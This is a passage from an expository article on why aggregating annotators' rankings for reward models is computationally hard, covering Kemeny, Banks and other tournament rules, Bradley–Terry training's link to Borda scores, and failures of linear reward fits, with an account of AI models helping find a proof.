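A cut edge is cheaper than an uncut one by M, whichever end is on which side. The arrows between the extra responses of different edges don't matter, because there are at most n⁴ of them and M is larger than that. The best ranking therefore sets every switch to one of its two positions and then chooses the positions that cut the most edges. Peters gives the exact threshold. A cut of at least k edges exists exactly when some ranking contradicts at most

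$$3nM^2+\sum_{\{i,j\}}\big(6(j-i)+3\big)M-kM+n^4$$

arrows, where n is the number of vertices and the sum runs over the edges. The first term is the unavoidable cost inside the gadgets, and each cut edge saves M from the rest.

Finally, three annotators have to produce this tournament. Peters renumbers the vertices so that the ends of every edge are at least six apart and have a vertex q exactly halfway between them, adding vertices without edges where necessary. The three rankings are then:

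| Annotator | Order of the gadgets | Order of the blocks in each gadget | Position of ℓ_e and r_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V_1 to V_n | A, E, F, B, C, D | inside V_i |
| 2 | V_n to V_1 | B, D, F, A, C, E | inside V_q |
| 3 | V_1 to V_n | C, D, E, A, B, F | inside V_j |

Annotators 1 and 3 outvote annotator 2 on the order of the gadgets. Within a gadget, the three orders give the right majority for all 15 pairs of blocks. For example, annotators 2 and 3 put D above A, and annotators 1 and 3 put A above B.

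Each annotator also controls how ℓ_e and r_e compare with one gadget. For V_i, annotator 2 puts both responses above the whole gadget and annotator 3 puts both below it, so these two cancel out and annotator 1 decides. Annotator 1 places ℓ_e directly below A and r_e directly above C, which gives the arrows the reduction needs. Similarly, annotator 2 decides the arrows for V_q and annotator 3 decides those for V_j.

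Every majority in the finished tournament is 2–1. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan explain, three annotators must split 2–1 on every arrow in a cycle of three responses. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three arrows, so the arrows get at most six votes in total. Each arrow needs at least two votes for a majority, so each gets exactly two.

The reduction runs in polynomial time, but under Peters's formula for M, it turns even a triangle into three rankings of about 14 billion responses. The proof therefore doesn't show that three rankings of a dozen responses are difficult to combine.

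Adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings extends the result to five, seven and all larger odd numbers. Together with the earlier result for even numbers, this makes finding a Kemeny ranking easy for one or two annotators and NP-hard for any fixed number from three upwards, so hardness does not require a large or unusually diverse crowd.

Changing the measure of disagreement doesn't necessarily help either. One could instead minimise the ranking's largest distance to any annotator, or the sum of its squared distances to all of them. Peters notes that existing hardness proofs for four annotators now carry over to three for both rules.

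### An independent proof

Madarasi proved the three-annotator result independently, also in July 2026, and had nearly finished his manuscript when Peters's paper appeared. His reduction also starts from maximum cut, but only for networks in which every vertex has four edges. It represents each vertex by six blocks that encode its side of the cut and six more as padding. It uses one extra response per edge instead of two. From any Kemeny ranking of the constructed instance, one can quickly recover a maximum cut of the original network.

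Madarasi also shows that the problem remains NP-hard when all three annotators are equally far apart. In his examples, any two of them disagree on two thirds of the pairs, which is the largest distance that three rankings can all have from one another. The problem is therefore hard even when no annotator is an outlier. The hardness depends on narrow majorities, because the problem becomes easy once more than two thirds of the annotators support every majority. His paper also covers the related task of finding only the top response.

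### How AI found the reduction

An AI model found the reduction that Peters published. He had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five annotators, with little success. They kept trying to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five annotators, which he considered a dead end. In July 2026 he warned GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra against this approach and gave it the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues. The OpenAI model, running in a mode that encourages it to use many subagents, found a proof for five annotators in one attempt after working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes.

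That first proof was complicated. Each vertex gadget had 26 parts instead of six, and additional "wall" gadgets kept the ranking in order. Peters simplified it over many rounds with GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He then asked Claude to work on the three-annotator case. Claude made little progress but left notes and scripts, which he gave to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra along with the five-annotator proof. After roughly four more hours, that model produced a correct reduction for three annotators.

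Peters describes his own mathematical contribution as mainly simplification. For instance, he suggested requiring the ends of each edge to be far apart, with a vertex halfway between them. This allowed a smaller gadget and removed several cases from the proof. The final six-block gadget came from a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions. He wrote the paper himself because he finds current models very bad at explaining their thinking to people.

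With help from Claude models, Peters also formalised the reduction's correctness proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. He has since begun a Lean library of other hardness reductions.

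## Is it easier to find only the best response, or to check a proposed ranking?

A developer may need only the top response, to choose the answer a model should give, or may already have a ranking and want to know whether a better one exists. Neither problem is easy in general, though both sound easier than computing a Kemeny ranking.

### Finding the top response

Finding a response at the top of some Kemeny ranking is NP-hard too, because a fast method for it would let us build a full Kemeny ranking quickly. We could put that response first, delete it from the data, and repeat with the responses that remain. This works because, once a response is first, the ranking violates the same comparisons involving it however we order the others, so the best continuation is a Kemeny ranking of the others.

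The number of votes contradicted by the best ranking with response a on top is the sum of three parts: the total number of minority votes, which is the same for every ranking; the margins by which a loses its contests; and the smallest total margin that any order of the other responses contradicts. In the four-response example, the best rankings with A, B or C on top are the three compared earlier, which contradict 45, 43 and 47 votes. D loses its contests by a total of 26, and breaking the cycle among A, B and C adds 2, so the best ranking with D on top contradicts 41 + 26 + 2 = 69 votes. With many responses, finding the third part means solving a separate feedback arc set problem for each possible top response.

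Deciding whether a named response is a winner, meaning that it tops some Kemeny ranking, is probably harder than any problem in NP. Finding a ranking that starts with B and has 43 disagreements with the annotators doesn't show that every other ranking has at least 43. Madarasi describes how to decide this with a hypothetical solver that instantly answers NP questions such as "Is there a ranking with at most t disagreements?" We ask this question for every possible t, first about all rankings and then only about rankings that start with B. With 20 annotators and six pairs, the number of disagreements lies between 0 and 120, so this takes 242 questions. B is a winner if the smallest t with a yes answer is the same both times.

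None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so we can ask them all at once. The class Θ₂ᵖ consists of the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide with one such batch of parallel questions. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, explains that we get the same class with far fewer questions, roughly the logarithm of the input's length, if each question may depend on earlier answers. In the example, we can find the lowest cost with seven questions by repeatedly halving the range, then use an eighth to check whether a ranking that starts with B achieves it.

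A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. One complete problem for Θ₂ᵖ is to decide whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has an odd number of members. Θ₂ᵖ contains NP, and complexity theorists strongly suspect it is much larger.

Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that recognising a Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Lampis proved the same for Slater winners, even with only seven annotators. He starts from a logic formula and asks whether any solution with the most true variables makes a particular variable true. Conitzer's tournaments represent each variable by blocks of responses. Lampis adds two responses to one block per variable, so that rankings that set the variable to true contradict slightly fewer majority preferences. He adds a third for the particular variable,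 which settles ties in its favour.

Peters expected the result to hold for three annotators, and Madarasi proved it for both rules. He reduces from the problem of deciding which of two networks has the larger group of users with no friendships between them. A specially placed response tops a Kemeny ranking exactly when the first network's group is larger. He also shows that deciding whether some Kemeny ranking puts one given response above another is Θ₂ᵖ-complete, as is deciding whether every Kemeny ranking does. A developer who only wants to know which of two responses would score higher under the best-fitting reward therefore faces an equally hard problem.

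### Checking a proposed ranking

Suppose a contractor delivers a ranking and claims that no other contradicts fewer judgements. If the claim is false, a better ranking proves it, and anyone can check that proof by counting the judgements each ranking contradicts. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs of this kind form the class coNP. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021), Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that recognising a ranking with the fewest contradictions, called a Kemeny ranking, is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured. Madarasi extended the result to three annotators.

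The 2021 proof reuses Karp's reduction from vertex cover. It starts from a network and a proposed cover, and it is coNP-complete to decide whether that cover is as small as possible. The reduction splits each vertex into an "in" copy and an "out" copy joined by an arrow. Removing these arrows for the vertices in the cover leaves a graph without cycles, which we can turn into a ranking. If no vertex can be dropped from the proposed cover, this is a Kemeny ranking exactly when no other cover is smaller.

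In a network where one central user has ten friends who don't know one another, the ten friends form a cover, and dropping any of them would leave a friendship uncovered. The central user alone is also a cover. The ranking built from the ten friends contradicts ten arrows, and once those arrows are removed, restoring any one of them would create a cycle. But a different ranking contradicts only one arrow. A test that tried restoring the arrows one at a time would therefore accept a ranking with ten times as many contradictions as necessary.

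Optimal rankings also don't all have short proofs of optimality, unless NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. If they did, we could prove that every ranking contradicts more judgements than a given limit, say 50, by presenting an optimal (Kemeny) ranking, the number of judgements it contradicts and the proof that it is optimal. But deciding whether any ranking stays within the limit is NP-complete, so short proofs for every case where none does would imply NP = coNP.

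An auditor can therefore reject a ranking by finding a better one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the ranking is the best. Sometimes a simple lower bound does prove it, as in the four-response example, where the minority votes plus the margin of the cycle's weakest arrow equal the number of judgements the best ranking contradicts. When cycles share arrows, we can divide each shared arrow's margin among them and add up the extra contradictions each cycle still forces. Unless NP = coNP, this bound must fall below the true minimum on some datasets, because otherwise it would always give a short proof that the best ranking is optimal. It can still limit how far a ranking is from the best. If a ranking contradicts 1,020 judgements and the auditor can show that every ranking contradicts at least 1,000, then that ranking contradicts at most 20 more than necessary.

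*A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* concludes that Kemeny's rule is unlikely to be useful in practice, because a rule that people use should let them check the winner in polynomial time. This conclusion is too strong for small sets of responses, where an auditor can try every ranking.

Under Kemeny's rule, an annotator who wants to promote a particular ranking doesn't face the same difficulty as the auditor. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that the annotator's best strategy is to submit that ranking. Replacing any other vote with it reduces its total disagreement with the votes at least as much as it reduces any competitor's. Under Borda scoring, an annotator may have to submit a different ranking from the one they want, and finding the right one can be NP-hard.

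### Other definitions of the best response

These results define the best response as the top of a ranking that minimises contradictions. Other definitions can be much easier to compute. Finding a Borda winner, for example, only requires adding up votes. In a cycle where all the margins are equal, each response gains as much from the contest it wins as it loses in the other, so the cycle doesn't affect which response has the highest Borda score. The Kemeny rule, which minimises contradictions, requires choosing where to break the cycle. Zwicker, in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces the hardness of finding Kemeny winners to this cyclic part of the margins.

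Several rules use only the directions of the arrows in a tournament. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, compares them on small examples. One example has four responses, here named E, F, G and H. E beats F and G, F beats G and H, G beats H, and H beats E.

| Rule | A response wins if | Winners | Recognising a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | it wins the most contests | E, F | polynomial time |
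| Uncovered set | it beats each other response directly or beats something that does | E, F, H | polynomial time |
| Slater | it tops a ranking that contradicts the fewest arrows | E | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Banks set | it tops a group without cycles, and no response beats the whole group | E, F, H | NP-complete |
| Tournament equilibrium set | it survives a recursive test of its challengers | E, F, H | PSPACE-complete |

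The von Neumann winner, which is a distribution over responses, is another choice that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time.

It is easier to find a Banks winner than to check whether a particular response is one. Brandt and colleagues describe Hudry's procedure, which goes through the responses in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far. The last response kept is a Banks winner, because every response left out lost to something in the group. In the example, the order H, G, F, E leads to F, while the order E, F, G, H leads to H. To check whether a particular response is a Banks winner, we have to decide whether some order leads to it, and Bachmeier and colleagues show that this is NP-hard even with five annotators. A developer who will accept any Banks winner can therefore use Hudry's procedure, but checking whether a deployed model's answer is a Banks winner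 requires solving the NP-hard problem.

The tournament equilibrium set, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, treats some defeats as more serious than others. A response's serious challengers are those the same rule selects from the responses that beat it. The rule finds the smallest sets that contain the serious challengers of all their members. In the example, only H beats E, and only E beats F. F and G both beat H, but F also beats G, so F is H's only serious challenger. So any such set containing E must also contain H and F, and these three responses meet the condition on their own.

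Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, proved that deciding whether a given response wins under this rule is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes NP, coNP and Θ₂ᵖ. Their reduction starts from logic formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that…" and uses the rule's recursion to evaluate the nested conditions. But in every hard tournament they construct, some response loses to at most three others, and they prove that one winner can then be found in quadratic time. It is still unknown whether a fast method can find a winner in every tournament.

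A rule that is easy to compute may still need many human judgements. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm must ask about all n(n − 1)/2 pairs to find the Copeland winners, or 4,950 pairs for 100 responses. Finding the uncovered set also takes a number of comparisons proportional to n². Far fewer comparisons are enough if a small group of responses beats every response outside it.

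### Allowing the truth to be cyclic

Another way to choose a response is to find the one most likely to be best, given how annotators make mistakes. In the Mallows model, where the truth is a ranking, this means adding up, for each response, the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, show that it becomes easy if both the annotators' judgements and the truth may contain cycles. They suggest that such cycles could arise when people compare options on several qualities at once.

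Their model assumes a hidden true tournament in which, before anyone votes, each pair is equally likely to point either way, independently of all other pairs. Every annotator judges every pair and gets each one right with the same probability p > ½, again independently. The best response is the one that beats all the others in the true tournament, if there is one. Let m(a, b) again be the margin of a over b, which is negative if a loses. Then

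$$P(a\text{ is best}\mid\text{votes})=\prod_{b\ne a}\frac{1}{1+\varphi^{\,m(a,b)}},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Each factor is the probability that a truly beats one other response. The pairs are independent, so we can multiply these probabilities and ignore all contests that don't involve a. Allowing cycles only in the annotators' judgments would not be enough, because if the true preferences had to form a ranking, the pairs would still constrain one another and the hard sum would remain.

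In the four-response example with p = 0.6, the formula gives B about a 20% chance of being the best response, A 11%, C 6% and D almost none. These add up to only 37%, so under the model there is a 63% chance that no response beats all the others.

The answer also depends on p. When annotators are very reliable, the formula selects the response whose lost contests have the smallest total margin, a rule due to the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Here that is B, which loses only to A, by 2. When annotators are barely better than chance, the formula selects the response with the highest Borda score, which is A, with 39 votes to B's 33. In this example, the result changes from A to B when p reaches about 0.55. When p is unknown, Elkind and Shah propose returning every response that is most likely to be best for some value of p. In their simulations with five or seven responses, this method returned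 a single response more than 80% of the time.

If we put the winner under Tideman's rule first and order the other responses as well as possible, the ranking's total disagreement with the human preferences is at most twice that of a Kemeny ranking. In simulations, it was less than 0.3% higher on average. Ordering the other responses optimally is still NP-hard, but a developer who needs only one response can skip that step.

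The independence that makes the formula easy to compute is a strong assumption. It means that knowing a truly beats b and b truly beats c doesn't change the probability that a truly beats c. Before any votes arrive, the chance that a best response exists among n responses is n/2^(n−1), which is 50% for four responses, about 2% for ten and 0.004% for twenty. The assumption is hard to defend if most responses differ in a quality that nearly everyone judges the same way, such as whether the code runs.

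## If exact fitting is NP-hard, why does reward-model training run fast?

Reward-model training runs fast because it minimises a smooth function of the rewards instead of finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. The rewards at the minimum may order the responses differently from that ranking.

### A smooth substitute for counting errors

Suppose an annotator prefers a to b, and let t = r(a) − r(b). The fitting cost for this pair is 0 if t is positive and 1 otherwise. Bradley–Terry training instead uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−t)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss is about 0.13 if t is 2, 0.69 if t is 0, 2.13 if t is −2 and 5.01 if t is −5. It is positive even when the rewards order the pair correctly, and it grows with the size of the error.

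An error count gives an algorithm little guidance because most small changes to the rewards leave every pair in the same order and the count unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss has a slope that shows which way to move. It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its overall minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill approaches the best value. The loss for one judgement is convex because its second derivative with respect to the score difference t, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), is positive, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The convexity argument holds if every response has its own score that the algorithm can set freely.

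If some ranking agrees with every judgement, solving the substitute problem also solves the original. Spreading the scores out in that ranking's order brings the total loss as close to zero as we like. Once the total is below ln 2, about 0.69, the scores must agree with every judgement, because a single disagreement adds at least that much. When the judgements conflict, a solution to the substitute problem may not solve the original.

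### Why the minimum follows the Borda score

Suppose that the data contain every pair of responses equally often. Up to a constant factor, the total loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{a\neq b}P(a\succ b)\,\ln\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

At a minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward r(a) is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The right-hand side is a's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that quantity. The model therefore predicts each response's total number of votes correctly, even if it gets individual contests wrong.

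To compare two responses, add σ(0) = ½ to both sides. The left-hand side becomes f(r(a)), where

$$f(t)=\sum_{b}\sigma\big(t-r(b)\big)$$

now runs over all the responses, including a. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse holds too.

Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the equation for the vote totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The same argument works if a developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from some distribution, but with a Borda score that gives more weight to more frequent opponents. If pairs appear with arbitrary frequencies, the vote totals still match, but the reward order can differ from the Borda order.

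### What training returns in the four-response example

For the four-response example, solving the equations above gives these rewards, with D's set to 0:

| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward | Position in the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 1.18 | 3 |
| B | 33 | 0.86 | 1 |
| C | 31 | 0.76 | 2 |
| D | 17 | 0 | 4 |

Training ranks A first, although 60% of the annotators prefer C to A. The fitted model predicts the opposite, that 60% prefer A to C. An underestimate of A's votes against D offsets this error, because the model predicts that only 77% prefer A to D when all of them do. A received 11, 8 and 20 votes against B, C and D, and the model predicts 11.6, 12.1 and 15.3, which also add up to 39.

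The fitted order contradicts two more judgements than the Kemeny ranking, but A can still be a reasonable choice. Nine annotators rank B first but seven rank it last, whereas nobody ranks A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda scoring typically favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. They also report the standard complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

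The influence of D, which loses to every other response, is harder to defend. Without D, the Borda scores are 22 for B and 19 each for A and C, so training would put B first. The Kemeny ranking of A, B and C is the same with or without D. Duplicates cause a similar problem. If the data also contained two near-copies of C, B would again come first, with 59 votes to A's 55. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, so the order can depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Near-copies then divide one weight between them. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

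The later training step magnifies differences in reward. In the standard set-up, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. A's reward is 0.32 higher than B's, so if β is 10, A's probability relative to B's rises by a factor of about 25.

Training can return the wrong order even when there is no cycle and the exact problem is easy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose true order is A, B, C. In one version, 60% of judgements favour A over B, 60% favour A over C and 88% favour B over C. Every majority is correct, so sorting by majority wins gives the right ranking. But B's Borda score, the sum of its win rates against the other two responses, is 1.28 and A's is 1.20, so Bradley–Terry training puts B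 first.

Xing attributes such data to limited attention. Annotators may split nearly evenly over two responses because the responses are almost equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Bradley–Terry training treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing proves that no method can distinguish the two cases using only the recorded choices, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

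### When a finite minimum exists

The Borda proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards. We draw an arrow from response a to response b whenever at least one annotator prefers a to b. If annotators have compared every pair, such a minimum exists exactly when the arrows lead from each response to every other, directly or through other responses.

If the arrows don't connect every response to every other, some group of responses never loses a vote to the rest. Raising the rewards of that whole group keeps lowering the loss, so the rewards grow without limit. If the arrows do connect every response to every other, moving two rewards far apart makes the rewards strongly contradict at least one recorded judgement, and the added loss from that judgement eventually outweighs any reduction elsewhere. In the four-response example, no annotator prefers D to A, but some prefer D to C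 and some prefer C to A, so the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards.

A small penalty on large rewards, such as λr(a)²/2 for each response, guarantees a minimum at finite rewards for any data. It also preserves the Borda order, because it adds λr(a) to f(r(a)) in the proof and the sum still increases with the reward.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Each preference probability then becomes 0 or 1, so the sum in the proof becomes the Copeland score. Training orders the responses by this score, which gets Xing's example right. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that this version puts a Condorcet winner first if one exists, and recovers the full majority ranking if the majorities form no cycle.

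When the preferences contain a cycle, training on majority labels still doesn't minimise contradictions. In the four-response example, A, B and C each win two contests and receive equal rewards. D wins none, so its reward falls without limit unless a penalty stops it. Majority labels also give the 11–9 vote for A over B the same weight as the 20–0 vote for A over D.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF already works this way, because usually only one annotator judges each pair and that person's choice is automatically the majority. This only partly explains it, because the fitted order follows the recorded labels, and a single label often differs from what most annotators would choose. When 55% of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator prefers B 45% of the time. The expected number of recorded wins for a response is the sum of its preference probabilities, which is again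 its Borda score divided by the number of annotators. With one random label per pair, a response's wins are therefore proportional to its Borda score on average, but quite noisy on any one prompt.

### Rewards computed from features

A table of free scores says nothing about a response that isn't in it. A reward model has to score new responses, so it computes the reward from its internal representation of the prompt and response, a list of d numbers called features. In the simplest version the features φ(a) are fixed and the reward is linear,

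$$r(a)=\theta\cdot\varphi(a)=\theta_1\varphi_1(a)+\dots+\theta_d\varphi_d(a),$$

and training adjusts only the weights θ. The Bradley–Terry loss is still convex in θ, so finding its minimum remains easy.

Minimizing the number of misordered judgements remains NP-hard. The reward orders a judgement for a over b correctly exactly when θ · (φ(a) − φ(b)) is positive, so the task is to find weights θ that have a positive dot product with as many of the difference vectors φ(a) − φ(b) as possible. The feedback arc set problem is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

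The weights define a flat boundary through the origin, and the developer wants as many difference vectors as possible on its positive side. Johnson and Preparata prove in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* that finding the best such boundary is NP-hard. The problem came from political science, where each point represents a voter's views on d issues and the best direction is a position that a majority might support. Their proof applies directly to reward fitting because all their boundaries also pass through the origin.

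The proof reduces from a version of MAX SAT in which each condition has two parts, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each variable gets a feature, and the sign of its weight says whether the variable is true or false. An additional feature has the weight θ₀. The example condition becomes a judgement with the difference vector (4, −4, 1), where the last entry is for the additional feature. Further judgements, numerous enough to outweigh all the conditions together, force θ₀ to be positive and every variable's weight to be at least θ₀/4 in size. If a condition fails, each of its two variables contributes at most −θ₀ to the product of the weights and the difference vector. The product is then at most −θ₀ − θ₀ + θ₀ = −θ₀, so the reward gets that judgement wrong. If the variables' weights are 1 or −1 and θ₀ is 1.5, the product for every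 satisfied condition is at least 4 − 4 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the reward gets those judgements right. The reward with the fewest errors therefore satisfies the most conditions.

This hardness can arise without a cycle within any prompt. Each judgement can belong to a different prompt with only two responses, one whose features equal the difference vector and one whose features are all zero. No prompt then contains a conflict, so scores chosen freely for each response would fit all the data perfectly. The conflict arises because the same weights θ determine the scores for every prompt.

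The proof needs only the feature values −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 4, but the number of features, d, matters. For a fixed d, Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm that handles n judgements in time proportional to n^(d−1) log n. They consider it attractive when d is about 4 or less, whereas a language model typically has thousands of features.

### Why an approximate linear fit is hard too

Getting half the judgements right is trivial, because if weights θ get fewer than half right, then −θ gets more than half right, as long as no product is exactly zero. Doing much better is also NP-hard in the worst case, even when a nearly perfect reward exists.

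The results come from the theory of learning a halfspace, which is a rule that outputs yes when w · x is at least some threshold and no otherwise. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved that, for examples whose features are all 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly classifies noticeably more than half of the labelled examples, even if some halfspace correctly classifies all but a tiny fraction of them. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues independently proved the same bound for real-valued features in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (2006). Earlier proofs had ruled out only guarantees very close to the optimum, such as correctly classifying 84/85 as many examples as the best halfspace does.

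Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) showed in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that the result holds even if a very simple rule explains nearly all the examples. The rule is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all be met, such as "the code runs and the explanation is short".

These halfspaces have a threshold, while a linear reward compares two responses and has none. To apply the results to rewards, we can give every example x an additional feature equal to 1 and pair it with a reference response whose features are all zero. The annotator prefers each "yes" example to the reference, and the reference to each "no" example. The weight on the additional feature then acts as the negative of the threshold. A product of exactly zero counts as a yes for a halfspace and as an error for a reward, but lowering the threshold very slightly removes all such ties without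 changing any of the halfspace's answers. Every halfspace therefore corresponds to a linear reward that gets the same number of examples right, so the hardness carries over.

So when a linear reward could fit 99% of a developer's data, no fast method is guaranteed to find weights that fit even 51%, unless P = NP. This is because the remaining 1% of judgements can be wrong in the most harmful places. If annotators make independent random errors, fast algorithms can learn halfspaces, as the 2010 paper notes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that linear programming finds suitable weights quickly if the judgements contain no errors. It only has to satisfy r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 whenever an annotator prefers a to b.

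### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

If every annotator ranks a above b, Bradley–Terry training with free scores never ranks b above a. This is because a gets at least as many votes as b against each other response, and all the votes against b, so it has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

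A version of their construction needs three annotators and six responses with two features each:

| Response | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | a′ | (1.9, 1) |
| b | (1, 1) | b′ | (0.9, 1) |
| c | (0, 0) | c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) |

Two annotators rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c from best to worst. The third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 0.42 on the first feature and 0.09 on the second, which give c a reward of 0 and c′ a reward of about −0.04. The fit therefore ranks c above c′, even though all three annotators prefer c′ to c.

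A better linear reward exists. Weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the ranking of the first two annotators exactly, so they agree with every majority and with the unanimous preference. This means that training also misses a majority ranking that was within its reach. (The published proof gives unsuitable weights for the first group of annotators, an error that Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note and say is easy to correct.)

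The failure occurs because the judgements influence the weights unequally. The twelve pairs that compare responses with different letters (a, b or c) have long difference vectors, and the annotators split two to one on all of them. Their combined loss largely determines the weights. The vector from c to c′ is very short, so even a unanimous judgement about it has only a slight effect on the weights. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Large weights increase the loss when annotators disagree over the long vectors, and frequent or long comparisons have the most influence on how training allocates the remaining budget.

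Perfect agreement is rare in a large group of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the "annotators" can also be a few written principles. Some developers judge responses separately on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be better than another on all three and still receive the lower reward.

### More expressive models and richer features

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward function doesn't solve the problem in general. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct an example with three annotators and two-feature responses in which the Bradley–Terry fit reverses a unanimous preference. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the weights are suitably bounded.

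The polynomial construction starts with two responses at the same point and enough others to leave only one polynomial with the lowest loss. It then moves one of the two very slightly in a direction that every annotator prefers but in which that polynomial's score falls. The best polynomial changes only slightly, so it still ranks the moved response lower. For degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses. A model with enough capacity for a particular dataset could set the scores freely and would rank its unanimous pairs correctly, but the theorem shows that no fixed capacity is enough for every dataset.

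Richer features also reveal more disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward's excess loss (its loss beyond that of a model that knows every preference probability) into two parts. One part comes from responses that the features can't tell apart. The other comes from preferences, such as cycles, that the features can distinguish but no scalar reward can fit.

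In their example, three responses form a cycle: two thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. Suppose first that the features can't distinguish y₁ from y₃. Both must then get the same reward, although two thirds of annotators prefer y₃. The average preference between this merged pair and y₂ is even, so the cycle is no longer visible. If the features distinguish all three responses, the cycle reappears, and the best reward gives all three the same score. The predictions are 50% for every pair in both cases, so the total excess loss is the same, but it comes from the features' inability to distinguish y₁ from y₃ in the first case and from the cycle in the second.

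In experiments with joke ratings, sushi preferences and judgements of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. If adding features never merges responses that the model could already distinguish, every earlier reward remains available and the best possible fit can't get worse. Cycles alone therefore can't explain why the loss rises with more features, and the rise must reflect some further limit, such as a restricted scoring function, imperfect training or too little data.

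### Repairing the linear fit

Replacing each set of judgements with the majority's choice works well for free scores but only partly for linear ones. Ge and colleagues show that it recovers any majority ranking that a linear reward can express, but it can still violate unanimity. Every other linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can also violate unanimity.

The alternative rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and accepts the first one that some linear reward could place there without violating a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking agrees with every unanimous preference, and it matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce that ranking. The rule assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's own ranking, which may not hold for real people and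 features.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. The linear Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity if the difference vectors all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different preferences. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each vector before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features, and even with such data the fit can miss a majority ranking.

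Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and judgements as they are and let the reward deviate from a linear function. They give each response a as much individual correction ε(a), or slack, as it needs:

$$r(a)=\theta\cdot\varphi(a)+\varepsilon(a).$$

For example, if three responses a, b and c have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rank them a, b, c or c, b, a. To get b, c, a, we can set θ to 1 and add a correction of 1.001 to b, which gives rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2. A linear program finds the smallest total correction for which the rewards satisfy all the chosen preferences by a fixed margin. This total measures how far the annotators' preferences are from any that a linear reward on these features can fit.

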